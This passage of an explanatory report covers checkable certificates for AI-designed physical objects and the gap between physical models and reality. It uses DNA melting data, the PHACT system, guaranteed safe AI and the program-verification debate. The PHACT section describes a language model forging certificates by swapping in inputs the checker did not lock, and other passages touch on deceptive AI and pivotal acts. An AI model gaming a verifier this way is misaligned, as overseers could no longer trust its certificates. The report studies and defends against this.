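# The gap between model and reality in certificates for physical designs made by AI

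## Why designs made by AI systems would be checked before use

An AI system can design a physical object, such as a drug molecule, an alloy or a bridge, and supply a proof that the design will do what someone asked for. If a simple computer program can check the proof line by line, people can rely on the result without relying on the system that produced it. Such a proof is called a certificate. But even a correct proof is about equations that represent steel or DNA, and those equations may be wrong. A model-reality gap is any difference between the equations and the world that could change whether the design works.

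Long before AI, engineers used calculations to check designs before building them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once civil engineers had a deeper theory of structures. AI changes who produces the design. A human bridge engineer can lose their licence, learned from much the same textbooks as the people who inspect the drawings, and can explain an odd-looking joint. An AI system can also produce explanations, but nobody can yet be sure that they match how it arrived at the design, and a system with bad aims could produce reassuring ones. Certificates are attractive because they remove the need to rely on the designer's explanation.

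### Finding and checking

A sudoku shows why checking AI-made designs before use might work. The puzzle is a grid of nine rows and nine columns with some digits already printed. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. Solving a hard one can take an evening, but checking a completed grid takes only 27 small inspections, one for each row, column and box, and a glance to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged. The checks don't depend on who filled in the grid, so a wrong one fails whether it came from a champion, a guesser or a cheat.

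The claim that a puzzle has only one solution is harder to check. A filled-in grid is no evidence for it, because another grid might also work. The person who set the puzzle has to supply an argument that rules out every alternative, and the checker has to follow it. The argument may take hundreds of steps, but each step can still be easy, and following an argument is usually much less work than discovering it. Claims about physical things often need this kind of argument, because a claim like "the bridge stands under any load up to 40 tonnes" covers more cases than anyone could try one at a time.

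As a physical example, suppose an AI system proposes the short DNA strand GATCCGGATC for a job that requires a melting temperature of at least 45 °C. A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. Two strands with matching sequences, such as two copies of this one, pair up into a double helix, or duplex. Heat separates them, and the melting temperature is the temperature at which half of the duplexes have separated. Many medical tests work only if this temperature falls where the test's designer intended.

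Nobody has to make the strand to get a first answer. Chemists use the nearest-neighbour model, which treats the stability of a duplex as a sum of contributions from each pair of adjacent bases, plus small terms for getting the helix started and for symmetry. GATCCGGATC has nine adjacent pairs, of only four kinds. The contributions come from tables that laboratories have fitted to melting experiments; SantaLucia (1998), in *A unified view of polymer, dumbbell, and oligonucleotide DNA nearest-neighbor thermodynamics*, compared the tables of seven laboratories and found that a single set, derived from 108 short duplexes, describes DNA melting adequately. The sums give a change in heat content, ΔH°, and a change in entropy, ΔS°, for the joining of two strands, and the melting temperature (in kelvin) follows:

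T_m = ΔH° / (ΔS° + R ln C)

Here R is the gas constant and C the total concentration of strands. The tables apply to very salty water, so a last step converts the result to a less salty solution. In *Validation of the nearest-neighbor model for Watson–Crick self-complementary DNA duplexes*, Ghosh, Takahashi and colleagues (2019) made this calculation for GATCCGGATC in a solution about as salty as the body and got 48.7 °C. The strand passes with a margin of 3.7 degrees, which is the distance between the prediction and the limit.

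Finding a strand that only has to meet a temperature limit is not hard either, since a great many will do. The search becomes hard when the strand must also bind one particular target and none of the dozens of other strands in the same tube. The designer then has to search more than a trillion possible strands of twenty bases for one that meets every demand at once, while the checker only has to do the calculations for the proposed strand.

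### What a certified claim consists of

The rest of this section uses five terms, which the strand can illustrate. A *design* is a full description of a physical thing that someone might build or release. The strand's design is its ten letters. The *physical model* is the set of equations, parameters and assumptions that stand in for the world when someone checks the design. For the strand, it includes the rule that contributions add up, the table of numbers, the salt conversion, and the assumptions that two strands are either wholly paired or wholly apart and that they float in dilute salt water. The *specification* is the formal statement of what the design must or must not do, in this case have a melting temperature of at least 45 °C. A *certificate* is a mechanically checkable proof or computation showing that the design meets its specification in a given physical model. The strand is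 a small enough case that the written-out sum is sufficient. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate.

The certified claim always has the form *in model M, design d satisfies specification S*. Dalrymple and colleagues describe proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI that have the same form, and note that such a guarantee can hold even if nobody understands how the AI system works internally.

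A claim that holds according to a model may not hold for the physical object, because the model's predictions can be wrong. In *Condition-aware learning enables robust prediction of oligonucleotide melting behavior across diverse chemistries*, Ferreira, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared measured melting temperatures with the predictions of several models. On 196 test cases with ordinary DNA, a nearest-neighbour model they had fitted to their own data was off by 0.86 °C on average. Primer3, a widely used program for designing DNA strands, was off by 2.35 °C, and another program, Visual OMP, by 6.99 °C, nearly always on the high side. Measurement noise cannot account for these errors, since repeat measurements typically differed by a tenth of a degree.

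The comparison does not rank the programs fairly. They ran on their default settings, while the fitted model had been trained on similar data, and the researchers, who work for the diagnostics company Cepheid, were presenting their own new model. Still, a certificate based on predictions that run seven degrees high will pass a strand that comes apart at 39 °C as fit for use at 45 °C, even if the program makes no arithmetic errors.

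### Four ways a certified design can disappoint

The checker may contain a programming error that lets a bad proof through. Even in the small calculation for GATCCGGATC, a checker that skipped the salt conversion would get a melting temperature of about 61 °C instead of 48.7 °C and accept the strand for jobs in which it would fall apart. The usual defence is to keep the checker short enough for people to read in full and to have someone else write a second one.

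The specification may be wrong. If the strand is meant for a medical test and also sticks to the patient's own DNA, the test is useless, but a specification that mentions only temperature would not rule the strand out. The difference between the specification and what people want from the design is called the specification gap. Dalrymple and colleagues count the difficulty of closing it among the basic problems of AI safety. One of their examples is a specification for automated medical research that limits how harmful the molecules it finds may be. To write that specification, somebody must first define harmfulness in terms a program can evaluate.

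The finished product may differ from the design. Chemical synthesis builds DNA one base at a time, and some strands in any batch are missing a base. A certificate for a particular ten-base sequence does not cover a strand with nine bases, just as a certificate for a bridge in one grade of steel does not cover a bridge built with a cheaper grade. Inspecting the finished product guards against this problem.

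The model may also be wrong. For example, the tables behind the nearest-neighbour model come from measurements in dilute solutions, whereas a living cell contains 200 to 400 milligrams of large molecules per millilitre, which can take up as much as 40% of its volume. Ghosh and colleagues imitated this crowding by adding other substances to the water and measured when the strand melted.

| Surroundings of GATCCGGATC | Melting temperature | At least 45 °C? |
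|---|---|---|
| Dilute salt water (calculated) | 48.7 °C | yes |
| With 40% PEG 200, a small polymer (measured) | 37.3 °C | no |
| With 20% dextran 70, a large polymer (measured) | 49.0 °C | yes |
| With 20% Ficoll 70, a large polymer (measured) | 51.5 °C | yes |

In the PEG solution, half of the duplexes would have separated into single strands at roughly body temperature. According to the chemists, small additives weaken the duplex by leaving less water available to it, while large ones favour the compact paired form by taking up room. The calculation is correct for dilute water but includes none of these effects.

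Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the nearest-neighbour model applies in crowded solutions and concluded that it does, in the sense that strands made of the same adjacent pairs still melted at nearly the same temperature. GGATCGATCC, which has the same pairs as GATCCGGATC in a different order, melted at 38.2 °C. So the additive rule held up, but the table of numbers used with it did not carry over. Crowding also doesn't explain every discrepancy. Another strand, ATGAGCTCAT, melted at 46.4 °C in plain dilute solution, against a prediction of 42.5 °C. That error of 3.9 degrees happened to be on the safe side, but it is larger than the whole margin by which GATCCGGATC passed.

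People can look for a bug by examining the program, a badly worded requirement by reading the text, and a defective product by inspecting the object. When the model is wrong, all three may pass inspection. For example, every line of the certificate can be valid, the specification can be right, and the strand in the tube can have the right ten letters, yet the strand still melts too early. The rest of this report is about wrong models.

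### World-altering designs in small pieces

Some of the interest in certificates comes from people considering far larger designs than a strand of DNA. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use the term *pivotal act*, which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes as a single, large act that turns humanity from a dangerous path onto a safer one. Critch distinguishes this from a pivotal process, in which many institutions and states bring about the change piece by piece. In the narrower sense used from here on, a pivotal act is an action large enough to end the period in which a badly aligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what people want, could cause a catastrophe. The usual example, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run advanced AI, with tiny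 machines built for the purpose. Yudkowsky does not recommend this and offers it only as a rough measure of how much power such an act would take. A *weak* pivotal act would need only an AI system too limited to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky denies that any such act exists.

Certificates suggest a way around that denial. Suppose that some world-altering device, too intricate for people to design, can be divided into thousands of components. A limited AI system designs one component and supplies a certificate for it, then other systems, or the same one started afresh, do the next. Each component gets a local check, which tests it against its own requirement without examining the whole device, and people assemble only the components that pass. No single system would need the ability to design the entire device or have an opportunity to bend it to its own purposes. People would not have to trust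 any of the systems, because a bad component would fail its check just as a bad sudoku grid does. But unlike a sudoku grid, which only has to satisfy the rules, a component also has to work in the world, and its local check compares it only with a model.

The DNA measurements give some grounds for confidence and some for worry. All 28 strands that Ghosh and colleagues tested in the PEG solution melted below the temperature predicted for a dilute solution, by 0.4 to 12.3 degrees. Once they had these measurements, they could correct the predictions with a linear formula (multiply the dilute value by 0.90 and subtract 3.39). The corrected predictions came within 1.2 degrees on average for 23 strands, after the researchers had set aside five that lay too far off the line. But the same correction would shift predictions the wrong way in dextran or Ficoll, and it was not available before the measurements.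 If the 28 strands had been components of one device, each with its own valid certificate, the uncorrected predictions would all have been too high.

Two questions follow. Can anyone establish that a physical model is accurate enough for the design at hand, especially when nobody can test the design before using it? Do the model's remaining errors invalidate otherwise sound checks, including thousands of local checks that all rest on the same model?

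## What a certificate for a physical design states

Under the plan that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, everything an AI system produces must pass a check before it takes effect. The plan covers all kinds of output, including a robot's next movement, a medical recommendation, and a design for a physical thing. The check needs three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if people acted on the output. For a design, this is the physical model from the previous section. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, including how much risk society will tolerate. The researchers would ideally leave that limit to public deliberation. The *verifier* looks for evidence that the output meets the specification in the world model, and produces the certificate. A few hundred lines of human-written code can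 check a proof, so people need to understand only the checker.

Without a world model, a verifier could still confirm facts about the text of a design, such as that a DNA strand has ten bases. To establish whether the strand stays paired in a tube at 45 °C, it would also need some account of how DNA behaves.

Besides proof that a design meets its specification, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, for example that a component breaks in at most one case in a million. That probability can be calculated only within the world model, so any mistake in the model carries over to it. To reduce such errors, their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more possibilities than will occur. This is demanding, since for the strand GATCCGGATC the model's builders would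 have to know in advance that crowding by other molecules matters.

### How accurate the world model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if successfully built.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
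| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The nearest-neighbour model of DNA would be at about level 3. Experts have examined it for decades, but its tables are based on melting experiments rather than derived from quantum mechanics. A high level does not guarantee accuracy, because an expert can audit a model thoroughly and still miss an effect that nobody has measured.

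Dalrymple and colleagues say that if language models write the world model as a program, a main challenge will be getting its predictions right. They also warn that a world model learned from data may be wrong with high confidence in new situations. Weighing many candidate theories by how well they explain the data would help in principle, but the exact calculation is usually infeasible. For level 4, they argue that today's best physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, so a specification could require that the system never leave those domains. This approach would take an immense amount of computation.

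They also answer the objection that the world is simply too complicated to model well enough. One answer is to put the uncertainty into the guarantee. Suppose a certificate covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that meets its specification in the model will then meet it in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a thousand steps, this comes to about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof does not supply ε, so to use the formula, somebody has to find ε by comparing the model with the world.

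Another, seemingly weaker answer is that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models can exist. But an agent can notice problems partway through a plan and adjust, so it can succeed with a model far too rough for certifying the whole plan in advance. People also might not be able to obtain the agent's model or understand it.

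Their last answer is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring a system while it runs and handing control to a trustworthy backup if observations stop matching the world model. That suits a car or a power plant, but no backup controller can take over from a molecule already in a patient's blood. Some of their own examples nevertheless involve acting on living things or on the whole planet. One is an AI system that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, and the world model would have to describe how the climate would respond to each intervention. Their conclusion lists accurate and interpretable world models among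 the problems still to solve.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple also launched a research programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme had £59 million and initially emphasised physical systems. In April 2025 it was funding nine teams to develop mathematical safety guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

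By November 2025, ARIA had abandoned the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose systems had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that training went to software tools for building models and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software interacts with physical equipment or operations, but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end.

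ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now emphasises cybersecurity. Its web page describes eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and it ends in late 2027. Physical systems remain a longer-term aim. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, lists possible applications that include processors, medical-device controllers and bioreactors, but no molecules or materials.

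ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that anyone tried to certify physical designs and failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the question than originally promised. Software is easier to certify than a protein because it runs on chips that engineers build to follow written rules. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

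Ammann's thesis describes planning tools whose recommendations carry checkable guarantees "relative to a formal model". It observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. For climate, epidemics and other complex scientific subjects, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent climate model could still be wrong.

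### A language model that may propose but not certify

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) presents PHACT (Physics-Anchored Certification), a small working example of such certification for physical designs. Vyas and Stoev work for Heysuvi Labs, which paid for the research. In PHACT, a language model proposes designs, and a separate program, the engine, acts as the checker and decides whether each one passes. The engine contains no machine learning, only ordinary code for published equations.

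An electronic filter is the simplest case. A resistor and a capacitor separate slow signals from fast ones, and the cutoff frequency between the two is 1/(2πRC), where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. Suppose a user wants a cutoff of 1,000 hertz with a 100-nanofarad capacitor, and the language model proposes a resistor of 2,000 ohms. The engine calculates a cutoff of 796 hertz and rejects the design. It also reports the size of the error and a correction, in this case 1,592 ohms, and the language model tries again.

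The process can end in one of three verdicts. *Certified* means that the engine has calculated that the design meets the goal. *Impossible* means that several genuinely different attempts have failed for the same physical reason. *Unknown* means that the goal lies outside what the engine can handle. *Impossible* is a weaker verdict than *certified*, which needs only one calculation, because a few failed attempts cannot show that no design would work, just as a few wrong grids cannot show that a sudoku has no solution.

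Vyas and Stoev wrote ten achievable goals and five impossible ones for each of five domains, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model.

| Domain | What the engine calculates | Achievable goals certified |
|---|---|---|
| Drone rotors | Thrust for hovering | 8 of 10 |
| DNA strands | Melting temperature | 8 of 10 |
| Pairs of orbiting bodies | Chirp mass, a combination of the two masses | 9 of 10 |
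| Electronic filters | Cutoff frequency | 10 of 10 |
| Drug nanoparticles | Stability against clumping | 9 of 10 |

In total, PHACT produced valid designs for 44 of 50, compared with 26 for the same language model without the engine. None of PHACT's six misses was a bad design that received a certificate. Two were technical timeouts, in three the language model stalled after a rejection, and in one it wrongly reported that an achievable goal was impossible.

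The comparison slightly favors PHACT because the engine that graded the final designs had also corrected PHACT's drafts, while the unaided language model received no corrections. Vyas and Stoev also found that a simple solver with no language model met all 14 targets they tried for filters and chirp masses. They conclude that the language model contributes by interpreting plain-language requests across unrelated fields, and that the physics comes from the engine.

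### Why the checker must calculate the answer itself

An independent checker is not enough if the designer can choose what it checks. One of the impossible goals concerns two orbiting bodies with masses of 36 and 29 times that of the Sun, and asks the system to confirm that their chirp mass is 50. (The chirp mass governs how fast the pair's gravitational waves rise in pitch as the two bodies spiral together.) The formula is

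M_c = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

Bodies of 36 and 29 solar masses have a chirp mass of 28.1, not 50, so the right response is to refuse. But in one version of PHACT, the language model sent the checker both the masses and their claimed chirp mass, so it could substitute a different pair. Two bodies of about 57.4 solar masses each do have a chirp mass of 50, and the checker would correctly confirm this. The user would then receive a valid certificate for the wrong pair of bodies, because the checker never received the user's instruction not to change the masses.

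Vyas and Stoev call this forgery. They ran three astrophysics goals of this kind five times each, with the language model always choosing its most probable next word, and 10 of the 15 runs ended in a forged certificate. When the model chose words more randomly, 6 of 15 runs did.

Their remedy is to sort the quantities in a problem by how they are set. Some, such as the two masses here, are fixed in the goal, and the language model cannot change them. The language model may choose others, such as the resistance in a filter. The engine calculates the rest, including the quantity being certified, and does not accept values for them from the language model.

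With this arrangement, Vyas and Stoev saw no false certificate in 80 adversarial trials. Fifty of the trials covered the 25 impossible goals, each given to two language models, Gemini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The other 30 reused the three astrophysics goals, 15 with extra randomness and 15 with a programming error that the researchers had deliberately put back into the engine. Thirty runs on three goals are not 30 independent tests, and Vyas and Stoev do not offer the result as an estimate of how often forgery would occur. They claim that the language model has no way to enter a false value, and they use the trials to check that the code works as intended. The claim still depends on the right masses getting from the user's request into the protected fields.

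A weak language model makes the system less useful, but does not make its certificates less sound. Llama, for example, certified only 33 of the 50 achievable goals, mostly because it stalled before reaching a verdict.

### What "false" means in these experiments

In these trials, a false certificate is one that the engine issues for an impossible goal. Vyas and Stoev wrote both the goals and the engine, and they used the same equations to decide which goals were possible. When they report that every certificate was true, they mean true according to those equations. They do not report building any of the certified designs or testing them in a laboratory.

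For DNA, the engine uses SantaLucia's nearest-neighbour model with a correction for salt. Vyas and Stoev confirmed that the engine's melting temperatures were within 1 °C of SantaLucia's published values, which shows that they had programmed the model correctly. This agreement doesn't show whether the predictions hold under conditions the model leaves out, such as the crowding that made GATCCGGATC melt too early.

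Vyas and Stoev acknowledge the limit and illustrate it with a colloid, a liquid with tiny particles suspended in it. Some drugs are colloids, and they can become useless if the particles clump. DLVO theory, named after Derjaguin, Landau, Verwey and Overbeek, is the standard account of whether particles will clump, and it adds up two forces. Van der Waals attraction pulls the particles together and grows strong at short distances. Electrical repulsion between their charged surfaces pushes them apart, and salt in the water weakens it. Together, the forces can create an energy barrier that keeps approaching particles from touching.

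A design can satisfy this theory, Vyas and Stoev write, and still fail in a laboratory where hydration forces matter. They give no figures, but a textbook version of the theory shows how it could happen. Take two particles with a radius of 50 nanometres and a surface potential of 30 millivolts, in water with about 0.6 grams of table salt per litre. With a typical strength for the attraction, their energy is roughly

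V(D) = 45 e^(−D/3) − 10/D

Here D is the gap between the particles in nanometres, and V is in units of thermal energy. The first term is the repulsion and the second the attraction. The barrier peaks at about 22 units, when the gap is about one nanometre. If the specification requires a barrier of at least 20 units, the formulation passes with a margin of about 2.

But a one-nanometre gap has room for only about three layers of water molecules. DLVO theory treats water as a smooth, continuous substance, which is a poor description at this distance. The molecules arrange themselves against the two surfaces, and disturbing that arrangement produces extra forces. These forces usually push the particles apart if the surfaces attract water, which would not harm this formulation, but they can pull the particles together if the surfaces repel water. An extra attraction of 3 units at the top of the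 barrier would lower it to about 19, and the formulation would fail its specification even though the engine's arithmetic was correct.

Vyas and Stoev intend the verdict *unknown* for cases beyond the engine's competence. But the DLVO equations contain no term for hydration, so the engine cannot use them to detect when hydration matters. Someone who already knows has to write a rule into the engine, perhaps one that returns *unknown* whenever the barrier peaks at a gap of less than two nanometres. The experiments did not test how well such rules work, because Vyas and Stoev wrote each of the 75 goals to be either achievable or impossible. They suggest that where no simple formula exists, the engine could be a surrogate, an approximate model that takes little compute. This would make the rules harder to write, since a trained surrogate returns a number whether or not its training data included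 anything similar.

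## The argument that a proof cannot establish a fact about the world

The engine in PHACT could not have discovered from the DLVO equations that hydration forces mattered. Since the 1980s, critics of software verification have argued that every formal proof has the same limit. Their argument applies to molecules and bridges as well as to programs, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof relates formal objects, such as equations and sentences in a logical language, to one another.
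2. A physical model is a formal object that leaves out part of the world.
3. Nothing in the model determines whether the parts it leaves out matter to the design.
4. Therefore, no proof in the model can settle whether the design will work in the world.

Critics and defenders of verification have disagreed about each premise, and even more about how much the conclusion takes away from a proof.

### A moonrise over Greenland

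On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

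His explanation uses a diagram with a computer on the left, the world on the right and a model in between. A proof of correctness compares a program with its specification, but people write both in terms of the model. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification will too, and a program can meet that specification and still raise the alarm. Smith thought computer scientists should call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Mathematicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions correspond to a model, which is the left half of the diagram. He wrote that nobody had a theory of the right half, the relation between model and world. Engineers can test models against experiment, but these tests provide evidence rather than proof.

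Simulations don't help show that a model matches the world, because programmers build them from the same kind of model. Smith was thinking of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American missile shield that would have needed about ten million lines of code and that nobody could have tested in a real attack. He observed that people usually accept a program because it has worked well for a long time where they need it, and that a proof is at best added insurance.

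He also imagined a contract that requires the inside of a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 °C. If a customer puts a running toaster on the middle shelf, the refrigerator will violate the contract, though no one would blame the manufacturer. To rule out this case formally, the contract would have to describe normal use, which means modelling the kitchen as well as the refrigerator. The strand GATCCGGATC raises the same difficulty, since its melting temperature depends on what else is in the tube.

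### The quarrel over Fetzer

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms from programs running on machines. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so people can prove things about it as they prove theorems. A running program causes physical events, and only experience can show how a physical system behaves. Fetzer concluded that a general and completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs will do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

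Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), that called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because he cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. They also took him to mean that verification is useless because it cannot provide certainty.

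In his reply, printed with the letter, Fetzer said the claim did appear, if not in those words, in work he had cited by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field. He also denied calling verification useless, and said he objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. In a later online exchange, Fetzer said he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

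Both sides can find support in Hoare's own words. In *Can Programs Be Verified?*, Rapaport (2012) quotes him as looking forward to a time when mathematicians had established with certainty that program, compiler and hardware were correct. People could then predict a program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare thus allowed that electronics can fail, but he expected mathematical certainty about hardware, which Fetzer thought impossible. Elsewhere Hoare called computers mathematical machines, then added that all the actual evidence was against this. The mathematician Richard Dudley complained that Fetzer had quoted only the first part.

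The most useful contribution came from the logician Jon Barwise (1989), who pointed out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that a theorem about a model of a computer carries over to the real computer if the model fits it closely enough. Mathematicians can seldom prove that the fit is close enough, and usually believe it because the model's predictions have been accurate so far. All applied mathematics has this limitation, and Barwise saw no reason to single out software for it. He thought computers were a favourable case, since people build them and know how they work. Their surroundings were harder to model, and he traced many failures of released programs to situations that nobody had anticipated. By that standard, a drug is a much less favourable case than a chip, because it acts in a human body, which people did not build and understand less well.

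Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later described the limit much as Smith had. Leveson (2020) wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" in *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. This does not mean she had changed her mind, since the ten had complained that Fetzer was refuting a claim nobody made.

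### Ladkin's objections

Peter Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) gives the most detailed answer to Smith. One of Ladkin's objections is that a sentence in a logical language doesn't have to be about a model. "There is something that holds five objects" can be a statement about everything there is, and then it is simply true or false. On this reading, a proof can connect sentences about the real world.

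A proof could start from an assumption about actual DNA, such as "each adjacent pair of bases contributes a fixed amount to the stability of a duplex". Its conclusion would then also be about actual DNA, but the proof would guarantee that conclusion only if the assumption were true, and the support for the assumption comes from melting experiments. Barwise noted that it makes little difference whether people build a model or state assumptions directly about the world, because the result is conditional in both cases. The argument therefore doesn't need the premise that proofs relate only formal objects, which is open to dispute.

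Ladkin also objected to Smith's remark that abstraction does "violence" to its subject. If he says that his jacket is red, the statement is no less true because he hasn't mentioned its size or its pockets. He is right, and leaving out other details doesn't make "this strand has ten bases" false either. But a predicted melting temperature can be wrong if the model leaves out something that affects the strand. When the model left out crowding by PEG, its prediction was more than eleven degrees too high.

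Some omissions do no harm even to a prediction. Space is not exactly Euclidean, but Ladkin notes that Euclid's geometry describes it exactly for surfaces of a square metre and calculations to three significant digits. The corrections from relativity are too small to show. Physicists know this because they can compare Euclid's geometry with a better theory and with measurements, since the size of the error cannot be worked out from Euclid's axioms.

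Ladkin's most philosophical objection borrows from George Berkeley's eighteenth-century reply to John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas of objects and never the objects themselves. Berkeley replied that in that case nobody could tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Ladkin argues similarly that if people had access to the world only through models, they could never judge a model good or bad. People do judge models, so they must have some other access to the world, and in some cases they could use it to write a specification without going through a model.

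This shows that people can know a good deal about how well a model fits without a general theory of how models relate to the world. But they get that knowledge through observation and measurement. A chemist who has melted a hundred strands has good evidence, but not proof, of how the next one will melt.

Rules that make a checker return *unknown* outside a model's limits, such as the two-nanometre rule for colloids, cover only the omissions somebody has thought of. Covering the rest would require a complete list of rules, and whether a list is complete depends on the world, not on the list's contents.

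The argument does not apply to some claims. Ladkin's examples are programs that carry out purely mathematical calculations, provided the hardware works, and specifications that are true as a matter of logic. In *Fetzer*, a short message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2019) observed that any program provably meets a specification of the second kind. The equivalent for DNA would be a certificate that "the strand will melt below 45 °C or it won't", which would be useless. It belongs at level 5 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, where the specification holds in every possible world. For systems like missile warning and automatic drug dispensing, Ladkin agreed that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the system matches what its users intend.

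### What a certificate adds to the evidence

Apart from those exceptions, the conclusion stands: no proof in a model can settle by itself whether a design will work. A much stronger claim would be that a certificate tells people nothing about the world, and that doesn't follow. A valid certificate establishes a conditional statement:

*If model M is accurate enough about design d, then d meets specification S.*

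Here "accurate enough" means that any error in the harmful direction is smaller than the margin. Whatever supports the "if" part also supports the conclusion, so

P(d meets S) ≥ P(M is accurate enough about d)

Suppose melting experiments make a chemist 95% confident that the nearest-neighbour model overestimates the melting temperature of GATCCGGATC by less than its margin of 3.7 degrees. With a valid certificate, the chemist can then be at least 95% confident that the strand will stay paired at 45 °C. This conclusion requires both the calculation, which applies the model to this particular strand, and the experiments, which justify the 95%.

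The defensible claim is that people can learn something about the world from a certificate only if they also have empirical evidence for the model. Certificates also make that evidence easier to collect because, as Smith granted, attempting a proof forces people to spell out the model they are relying on.

### Why agreement with data is not proof

The evidence for a model also has limits. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) examines these limits for models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which governments use when deciding where to bury nuclear waste. Engineers often use *verification* to mean showing that something is right relative to a model, including that a computer has solved the model's equations correctly, and *validation* to mean testing by experiment how well a model represents the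 world for a stated use. Oreskes and colleagues dislike both words because they suggest to the public that somebody has shown the model to be true. They argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system in that sense.

One reason is that natural systems are open. A system is closed if people have independently established that all its parts are correct, as in a proof in pure logic. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because her mother has died. Her statement was honest but incomplete. A groundwater model is incomplete too, because hydrologists measure how easily water passes through small samples of rock and then have to estimate the value for blocks that may be kilometres across. To know the values perfectly, they would have to dig up the whole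 region.

Another reason is that more than one model can fit the same data. In a simplified case, the flow of water through sand equals the sand's conductivity multiplied by the slope of the water level. Suppose well measurements show a slope of 1 in 100, and two hydrologists build models that both reproduce it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity of the sand | 10 metres a day | 1 metre a day |
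| Flow of water through each square metre | 0.1 cubic metres a day | 0.01 cubic metres a day |
| Slope of the water level | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Time for pollution to travel a kilometre | about 7 years | about 68 years |

The travel times assume that a quarter of the sand's volume is water-filled space. If model A is right, model B's conductivity and flow are both ten times too low. These errors cancel out in the slope, so no amount of water-level data from the wells would reveal them, but they don't cancel out in the travel time. Someone could use model B to produce a flawless certificate that pollution will take at least 50 years to reach a village a kilometre away, when it would actually take seven years.

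Dye in the water would distinguish the two models within months. Oreskes and colleagues therefore hold that a model becomes more probable as more observations, of more kinds, agree with it. They call this confirmation and treat it as a matter of degree. Calling the model true on that basis would be the logical mistake known as affirming the consequent. If someone says she will stay home and revise her paper if it rains, a friend who finds her doing so can't conclude that it is raining, since she may have stayed in for some other reason.

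Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five "post-audits" of groundwater models, studies in which researchers return years later to compare a model's predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, though such models often matched the past well. They usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions later changed.

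Five studies is a small sample, and groundwater is an especially hard case because each site is unique, mostly hidden and slow to respond. Chemists can make as many copies of a DNA strand as they like and watch them melt. They can't prove their model either, but they can gather far more evidence for it.

### Good enough for a purpose

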